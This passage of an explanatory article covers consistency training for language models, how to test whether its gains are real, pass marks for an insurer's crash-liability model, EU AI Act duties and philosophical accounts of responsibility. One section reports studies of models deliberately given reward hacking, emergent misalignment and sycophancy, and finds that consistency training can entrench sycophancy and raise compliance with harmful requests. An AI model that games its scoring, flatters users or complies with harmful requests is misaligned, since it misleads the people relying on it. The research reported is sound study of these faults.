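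Some of the gains carried over to new material. In one experiment, Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on some templates and tested it on five others, and both agreement and F1 generally improved. In another, they trained it on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other ten. Agreement rose in 64 of the 80 combinations and F1 in 74. They didn't train on WiC, CB or WSC in this experiment because the method had worked poorly on them, so the results don't show whether learning from unreliable majorities would harm a model's answers to other kinds of question.

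### Paraphrasing when answering

A model can also reword a question itself when it answers, without being retrained. Faghih and colleagues found that this improved performance by recovering some of the correct answers that the models otherwise gave only when the question was worded in certain ways.

If a model may decline to answer, judging such a method requires counting wrong answers as well as correct ones. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 40. After it starts paraphrasing, it gets 45 right and 35 wrong, and declines 20. Accuracy has risen by 5 points, but the model gives 15 more wrong answers, and the share of attempted answers that are right has fallen from 67% to 56%. A user who checks every answer might accept that trade, but a patient who relies on the answers probably wouldn't.

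### Firmer verdicts without better judgment

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a model that learns to argue well about moral questions also learns to judge them well. The researchers rewarded the model for the quality of its arguments, not for consistency, but its verdicts still became more consistent.

A larger model first extracted dilemmas from four classic novels. A logic program checked whether a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 of 185 dilemmas passed. The small version of Google's Gemma 4, called 4B in the study, argued about each dilemma from the standpoint of an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It wrote eight answers and compared every pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Answers that did well in these comparisons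 earned more reward.

The researchers tested the model on three existing benchmarks before and after training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, in ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Clears the narrator in both versions of a conflict (moral sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the framing of a request for advice | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
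| Chooses the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Verdicts became much steadier and more direct, but moral sycophancy barely changed. A model trained this way might blame the dispatcher over the driver regardless of whose name comes first in the question, but still clear whichever of them tells the story. Accuracy on fables fell, and the drop is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8 points). The model recognised ambiguity slightly more often than before (19.1% against 16.0%), so the steadier verdicts didn't come from overlooking the difficulty.

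The model itself graded whether its advice accepted the user's framing. Grading by a larger Gemma model that took no part in the training also showed an increase, of 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.0). The two graders flagged very different numbers of answers, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

The reward also led the model to use "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for firm verdicts has to base them on some premise, and that the user's own premise is the easiest to use. They haven't tested this explanation.

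Even the gain in consistency under reordering was limited to one task. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, its preference changed with the order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. If a company had used the same model to give verdicts and to grade them, the training would have made its grading less consistent while improving its verdicts.

Adding four chosen examples to the prompt made the untrained model even more consistent. It changed 2.1% of its verdicts when the options swapped places, and moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. It also labeled 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5 without the examples.

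De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model and ran each version of the training once. Two other versions, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's chain of thought, produced similar gains in consistency under reordering, but moral sycophancy was 3.7 to 4.6 points higher than in the main version. The gap between steadier and better verdicts therefore doesn't depend on a single training run, although it might differ in larger models.

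### When training strengthens a fault

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave a fault to open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied seven methods of consistency training to them. Researchers call models given a fault on purpose "model organisms".

In five of the methods, the model produces its own training answers, for instance by choosing the one it is most confident in or by revising a draft. The other two use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with an added cue that tends to trigger the fault. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to answer the prompt with the cue as it answered the plain one. Activation consistency training makes the model's internal activity on the two prompts more alike.

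| Fault | Example | Runs in which the fault shrank | Average change with the paired-prompt methods (activation / bias-augmented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how a task is scored | 63% | −55.2 / −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | Gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on one kind of bad advice | 72% | −17.2 / −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlations | Rates a restaurant review by whether it mentions "ambiance" | 50% | +9.5 / −13.2 points |
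| Sycophancy | Confirms a user's wrong arithmetic | 25% | +18.8 / +10.0 points |

The percentages in the third column must include the paired-prompt methods, because the run counts don't add up otherwise. Those methods reduced reward hacking in 39 of 40 runs. Without them, the figure for reward hacking would fall to about 53%. The figure for sycophancy would stay near 26%, so consistency training tends to increase sycophancy whether or not those methods are included.

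Africa and Mani's explanation is that training for agreement reinforces whatever stays the same across a model's answers. If a fault appears in only some answers, training can settle on the ones without it, which is impossible if the fault appears every time. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When a small and a large model answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Because this compares two models, it is only indirect evidence of how consistently a single model would show either fault when prompts are reworded.

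In a control experiment, Africa and Mani trained models on a single answer of their own to each prompt, without selecting or revising anything. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points), whereas having the model revise its drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. Some of the apparent benefit of consistency training may therefore come from further training on the model's own text, while choosing or revising answers strengthens sycophancy. Africa and Mani say a complete explanation is still missing.

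Irpan and colleagues (2025) found that consistency training with paired prompts reduced sycophancy in models that started without a strong habit of agreeing with users. Suppose one prompt asks who was at fault for a lorry crash, and the other adds "I'm the driver, and I think it was the dispatcher." If the model answers the plain prompt from the facts, training it to give the same answer to the second prompt removes the influence of the driver's opinion. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to plain prompts, so training them to copy those answers spread the sycophancy.

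The two findings are therefore compatible, and a further result supports this reading. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without assistant training, but changed it by an average of −0.2 points in versions that already had assistant training. Africa and Mani recommend reducing faults that a model shows consistently, such as sycophancy, before consistency training and testing for them again afterwards.

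The way researchers create these faults may also make some of them unusually unsteady. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) studied models after narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on one kind of example. They asked each model 175 short, clear questions, 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the replies into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ordinary chat models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question. Narrow fine-tuning multiplied this number by 1.1 to 2.3. When asked who it was, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities in 20 replies.

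Adding written reasoning to the training examples made the models more consistent, but not as consistent as ordinary chat models. Mixing in ordinary data restored the consistency of models trained on politically slanted answers about economics, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

One of their two least consistent models had learned reward hacking from the same kind of examples that Africa and Mani used. Consistency training may have suppressed reward hacking easily because narrow fine-tuning had made the behavior erratic. A model that picked up reward hacking during ordinary training might do it more consistently, and the same methods could then strengthen it.

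### Checking whether a gain is real

A new template is a fairly mild test for a model trained on other templates. A harder test changes something the training never varied, such as the narrator, a negation or the line of reasoning. If the model learned to ignore the order of "the dispatcher" and "the driver", the tester can write two versions of the story, one told by each of them. Testing unrelated behaviour matters too. After consistency training, the average score of Africa and Mani's models on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

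To measure the effect on accuracy, a tester should count the answers that became correct separately from those that became wrong. The tester should also train a copy of the model for the same length of time without the consistency score. Any improvement the copy also shows doesn't come from training for consistency. Repeating the training would show how much the results vary by chance.

Testers should count abstentions separately, because a model can become more consistent by declining to answer more often, or more accurate by guessing more often. Hejabi and colleagues didn't test abstention. In the lorry case, the tester could include some accounts that leave out why the brakes failed and others that give enough information to answer. A trained model should say "There isn't enough information" only for the accounts that leave out the cause, and answer the rest.

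The last check makes changes to the question that should change the answer. One of Africa and Mani's training pairs asks whether to leave a small emergency fund in a savings account or do something else with it. The second version adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. The warning about emergency savings should probably stay the same, but the user's attitude to risk is relevant to a long-term investment. A model that learned to ignore that attitude everywhere would give worse advice.

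The tester can therefore pair each harmless change with a relevant one. Suppose that before training, a model changes its verdict on the dispatcher for 12% of paraphrases, and for 70% of versions that also say the workshop had told her to ignore the warning light. If training lowers the first figure to 4% and leaves the second unchanged, the model has become more consistent. If the second figure also falls, to 30%, the model now responds less often to a fact that could clear her.

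## Setting a pass mark and deciding who answers for failures

Before using a model on real cases, a company has to decide whether the model's test scores are good enough. Suppose a motor insurer plans to have a model decide who was at fault in 10,000 crashes a year. The insurer needs a pass mark, a plan for claims where the verdict changes with the wording, and someone accountable to the people the model finds at fault.

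### Average or worst case

The right pass mark depends on what an inconsistent verdict costs. If the insurer's staff can correct one on appeal for about £200, the average rate of inconsistency is a good enough measure. At a rate of 1%, about 100 claimants a year would have received a different verdict under another wording, and correcting them all would cost £20,000. A model with half that rate would save £10,000 a year, so the insurer shouldn't pay more than that per year for the improvement.

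By contrast, a haulage firm that uses the model to decide whether to dismiss a dispatcher can't easily undo the harm, so it should require the same verdict in every wording it tries. The same model can look much worse by this measure. If each of ten rewordings independently changes a verdict 1% of the time, only about 90% of cases keep the same verdict in all ten. Like strict accuracy, this share depends on the number of wordings, so a worst-case pass mark has to state that number.

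It also matters who chooses the wording. A claimant who describes a crash once faces roughly the average reversal rate, but one who can resubmit the claim until the verdict suits him faces the worst case. At 1% per attempt, ten attempts would give him about a 10% chance of a reversal. Averages can also hide a group that fares badly. An overall rate of 1% could mean 10% among the tenth of claimants who write in a second language and none among the rest. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm*, an article on European AI law, proposes that requirements such as robustness should depend on how severe and how uncertain the risks are, which would justify a stricter pass mark for the dismissal than for the claim.

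Researchers who want to isolate the effect of wording subtract the disagreement that appears when a model is asked the identical question again. A pass mark should include that disagreement, because a driver who loses his claim is just as badly off whether the cause was random sampling or a synonym.

### How many cases to test

Suppose the insurer wants inconsistent verdicts, or flips, in fewer than 1% of cases. It collects n different crashes, has the model judge each one in two wordings, and finds no flips. If the true flip rate were p, the probability of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A model with a flip rate of 1% or more would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence in a rate below 1% means. If n cases produce no flips, the rate is below roughly 3/n with the same confidence, so a limit of 0.1% requires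 about 3,000 cases.

The 300 cases have to be independent and resemble the claims the insurer will receive. If the insurer wants to rule out a high failure rate among claimants who write in a second language, it needs another 300 cases from that group.

A test that allows no flips also rejects many good models. Allowing a few flips makes the test fairer but requires more cases.

| Flips allowed | Cases needed to put the rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
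|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% |

The insurer has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it repeats the 300-case test with new cases each time the model fails, a model with a true rate of 1% has about a 22% chance of passing within five attempts.

Some models may not be able to meet a 1% limit. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measured how often model graders changed their decisions when the researchers added surface noise to a text, such as social-media filler words. Each kind of noise on its own changed about 2% of the decisions made by the study's GPT model, while informal language changed about 12% of a Llama model's. A model with a 2% rate would have only about a 0.2% chance of getting through 300 cases without a flip. A model that blamed the dispatcher in every case would pass, so the insurer also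 needs a minimum for how often the verdict changes when a relevant fact does.

### Comparing the model with people

The insurer might reasonably ask how consistent its own staff are. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) is about unwanted variation in professional judgments, and its best-known example comes from an insurance company. In 2015, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 of the company's underwriters, who set premiums. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes him explaining that he measured disagreement by taking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. By this measure, premiums of £7,250 and £12,750 for the same policy would differ by 55%.

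*How noisy is your company?* (2021), a strategy+business review of the book, reports that this was also the median difference the audit found. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43%. In the book's survey of 828 executives in various industries, the median expected variation in expert judgments was 10%.

A company can repeat the exercise cheaply. NBC New York describes a procedure in which at least 12 experts each judge two or three realistic cases, in numbers or on a scale with at least five steps, and aren't allowed to talk to one another. The executives state beforehand how much disagreement they expect and how much they would accept. The amount they would accept is in effect a pass mark, and the insurer could apply it to the model too.

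The 55% isn't comparable to a model's flip rate, however, because it measures a difference in money rather than the share of verdicts that changed. The audit also compared different people reading the same file, while a consistency test compares one model's answers to different wordings. Kahneman and his colleagues call variation within one person "occasion noise", as when fingerprint examiners change their opinion of prints they saw weeks earlier. Repeat disagreement is the closest equivalent in a model. For a fair comparison, the insurer would give its adjusters and the model the same crashes, vary the wording for both, and count how often two claimants with the same facts get different verdicts. The adjusters' figure would include differences between colleagues, as it should, because claimants can't choose their adjuster.

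On that comparison the model might well do better. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of legal interpretation, found much more disagreement among people than among models, even across model families and prompts. But a more consistent model isn't always more accurate. Noisy underwriters charge some customers too much and others too little, which one executive estimated cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A model with a steady bias would misprice every policy in the same direction.

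Human performance can also be a low bar, because a model that matches experts may reproduce their faults. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared experts and models on disability assessments. Neither group showed a significant relationship between how well they judged a person to be functioning and how often they granted the benefit.

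### When wordings disagree in use

A model that passes will still give some inconsistent verdicts. To catch them, the insurer could put every claim to the model in three wordings, which triples the number of model calls. Suppose the verdicts differ on 500 of the 10,000 claims.

The easiest response is to abstain and tell the claimant that the model can't decide. That may be fine for a general question the user can look up elsewhere, but a claim still needs a decision, so abstaining only delays it. Abstaining can also leave much undecided, as it did for the agents that answered only when three runs agreed.

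Having an adjuster review the 500 claims at 40 minutes each would take about 330 hours a year. The adjuster should reach a verdict before seeing the model's, because an adjuster who knows that the model found the dispatcher at fault under two of three wordings is no longer giving an independent opinion. Because adjusters' verdicts differ so much, the insurer may want two adjusters on the most serious claims, at twice the cost. The insurer should also send adjusters a random sample of the other 9,500 claims, since a model can make the same mistake under every wording.

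The insurer shouldn't let the model decide which claims are hard enough to refer. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models which rules a fixed check could settle and which needed judgment. Their labels for borderline rules often changed when the rules were reworded.

For every claim, the insurer should record each wording tried, the verdict it produced, the model version and the name of whoever made the final decision. Otherwise an employee could rephrase a claim until the model gave the verdict he wanted, then file only that one. Storage is cheap, but the records contain personal details that the insurer has to protect. They could also help a claimant in court by showing that another wording produced a verdict in her favor, so an insurer may be tempted not to keep them.

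### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These would probably include a model that helps a court decide liability, and might include one that an employer uses to decide on dismissals, because the administration of justice and employment are both on the Act's list of high-risk areas. A motor insurer's claims tool is a less clear case.

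Article 15, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The systems must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Their instructions must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it.

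Article 15's requirement to perform consistently may demand much less than a consistency test would. It applies to levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over time, so a system that got 80% of cases right every month would arguably meet the accuracy part even if its verdicts on individual cases depended on the wording. The duty of resilience comes closer to covering differences in wording, since a claimant who phrases things unusually is a person interacting with the system. But Article 15 sets no maximum flip rate, doesn't mention paraphrases and doesn't require providers to publish a consistency score.

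The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the EU AI Act doesn't clearly define these terms, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in the provisions. Under the Act, the appropriate level of each depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*. A court therefore has more reason than a shop to demand consistent answers from an AI system, but the recital doesn't set a numerical pass mark.

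These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

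Technical standards could fill in the missing detail. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including accuracy and robustness. If a system complies with a standard that the Commission has formally accepted, authorities must presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target for the key standards.

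The standards that matter most for consistency, those on accuracy and robustness, look unlikely to be ready in time. DIN, the German standards body, lists a start date of 4 August 2026 for both the accuracy project, *AI trustworthiness framework*, and the robustness project, though experts may have begun drafting under earlier projects. Other parts of the series are further along. The draft on logging, which bears on what a company should record, went out for comment in May, and DIN set a 7 October deadline for comments on the human oversight draft. For now, a company that wants a numerical pass mark has to choose its own.

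### What developers publish

Some developers publish tests with paired prompts, though these measure political bias rather than blame. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Each pair makes a similar request from opposing political positions. For example, one prompt asks for an argument in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other asks for one in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

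| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic treats the four highest-scoring models as similar, which seems right because GPT-5 disagreed with Claude's grading of even-handedness on 8% of the pairs it checked, more than the gap between those four. Human graders disagreed with one another more often, 15% of the time, in a similar exercise. The models also ran with different settings, some with their developer's standing instructions and some without. The result for Llama is less certain than it looks, because Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on that model, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite response that didn't do what the user had asked.

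OpenAI has published a political evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, based on realistic conversations with ChatGPT. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), OpenAI said GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models.

An insurer can borrow the method but not the scores, because a model that writes equally good essays for two political parties can still blame whichever driver didn't tell the story. Anthropic gives no pass mark in its post either, and acknowledges that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias. It did publish the prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test on the newer models these developers have since released.

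### Would passing show a response to reasons?

Suppose a model passes every test the insurer can devise. Its verdicts change when relevant facts change, but not when irrelevant details do. Some philosophers think a similar pattern is part of what makes a person responsible for her actions.

The best-known account is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In their view, a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it was their own and responded to reasons. Through that process, the person must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern others can understand. A dispatcher who would keep a lorry in the yard because of a warning light, but not because of a warning light and smoke, does not show this pattern. The requirement for acting on reasons is weaker. The same process need only have led the person to act differently, for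 a good reason, in some possible situation.

A tester could look for the pattern by varying the strength of a reason. The model might judge a dispatcher who had no warning, one who saw a warning light, one who also heard the driver complain, and one who saw smoke as well. If the model assigns more blame with each added warning, regardless of who tells the story, its verdicts respond to reasons in an understandable way, at least in cases like these.

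That would still leave most of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions untested. Those conditions concern the process that actually produces an action, and different processes can produce the same verdicts. A simple program that counted words such as "warning" and "smoke" would pass the series above. The model's explanations can't establish which process produced its verdicts, because a chain of thought may leave out what determined the answer.

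Judging the dispatcher is also different from doing her job. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues that an AI system able to represent complex moral judgments may still lack the control that responsibility requires. A more relevant test would put the model in charge of releasing lorries and check whether it held one back after a warning. Even passing that test wouldn't establish that the model owned the process behind its decisions. For Fischer and Ravizza, people make such a process their own partly by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets of praise and blame. A model can answer "I take responsibility" to every wording of a question without seeing itself this way.

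Failing the tests wouldn't prove that a system couldn't be responsible, either. The underwriters in the insurance audit differed widely from one another, yet nobody concluded that they weren't answerable for their quotes. Responsibility seems to require some orderly response to reasons, but much less consistency than an insurer would want from a tool.

### Owning a reason

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that no score on such tests could make a language model responsible. In his view, a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action and later stand by it or disown it. To do that, it must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself and be able to regard its actions as its own. He compares a model's output to a thermometer reading of 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer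 has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake.

Keshet also rejects the idea that variation between runs is a kind of choice, because a random draw makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author. The same reasoning applies to consistency. Switching sampling off would make the model's answers more consistent, but by his criteria the model would be no closer to owning them.

Keshet's point about sampling is convincing, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion. Sampling only picks a token from probabilities the model has already computed, so it doesn't show whether that computation responds to reasons. For that, Keshet relies on older arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad that manipulating symbols can't by itself produce meaning. Philosophers who think the right functional organisation is enough for a mind reject those arguments. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes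 a similar split over moral agency, between those who would grant it to a sufficiently complex system and those who think it requires consciousness, understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Consistency tests can't settle that disagreement, because both sides could accept the same scores.

The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that people who can give reasons have always been able to answer for them too. A language model may be able to give reasons without being able to answer for them. One reply to the post says that a model can't make amends, pay a penalty or be compelled to do anything.

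### Who answers for a wrong verdict

Nobody has to settle that dispute before setting a pass mark. A workshop checks a brake gauge against known pressures, and recalibrates or scraps it if its readings are too far out. If a faulty gauge leads to a crash, investigators ask who last checked it and who kept using it. Whatever an insurer believes about machine minds, it can treat a model in the same way.

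In *The Invariant of Answerability*, Walton (2026) states the general principle that putting a machine between a person and an outcome may change who has to answer for it, but an answer is still owed to whoever the outcome affects. He treats whether anyone is available to give that answer as a separate question. He recalls Socrates' complaint that a written text can't defend itself when questioned. But a language model can produce a defence on request, so a driver who challenges a verdict may get a fluent justification and believe somebody has answered him. Walton's working paper leaves the arguments for these claims to later work, and he discloses that he runs a company to which they would apply.

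*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (Rigley, 2022) summarises the philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs's argument that a machine can supply the causes of its output but not a justification. He doubts that the people behind a system can easily answer in its place. So many designers, engineers and managers contribute that no one of them can fairly answer for the whole system, and they share too little to form a group that could. He suggests holding people accountable for particular parts, such as a data scientist for a bias in the data.

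Porter and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, but they think institutions can bear moral duties and legal liability. On that view, the driver can pursue the insurer without finding out which employee chose the prompt. The developer and the insurer may still blame each other, so they should divide responsibility in advance. The developer can answer for its published test results and for warning customers when it changes the model. The insurer can answer for the pass mark, the wordings and the rule for referring claims, and the adjuster for the claims she decides.

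Porter and colleagues add that a role shouldn't conflict with a person's other duties. An adjuster with a target of ten claims an hour has six minutes for each, so she can't review a claim that needs forty minutes. If she approves the model's verdict without reading the file, the insurer is responsible for setting that target as well as for the verdict.
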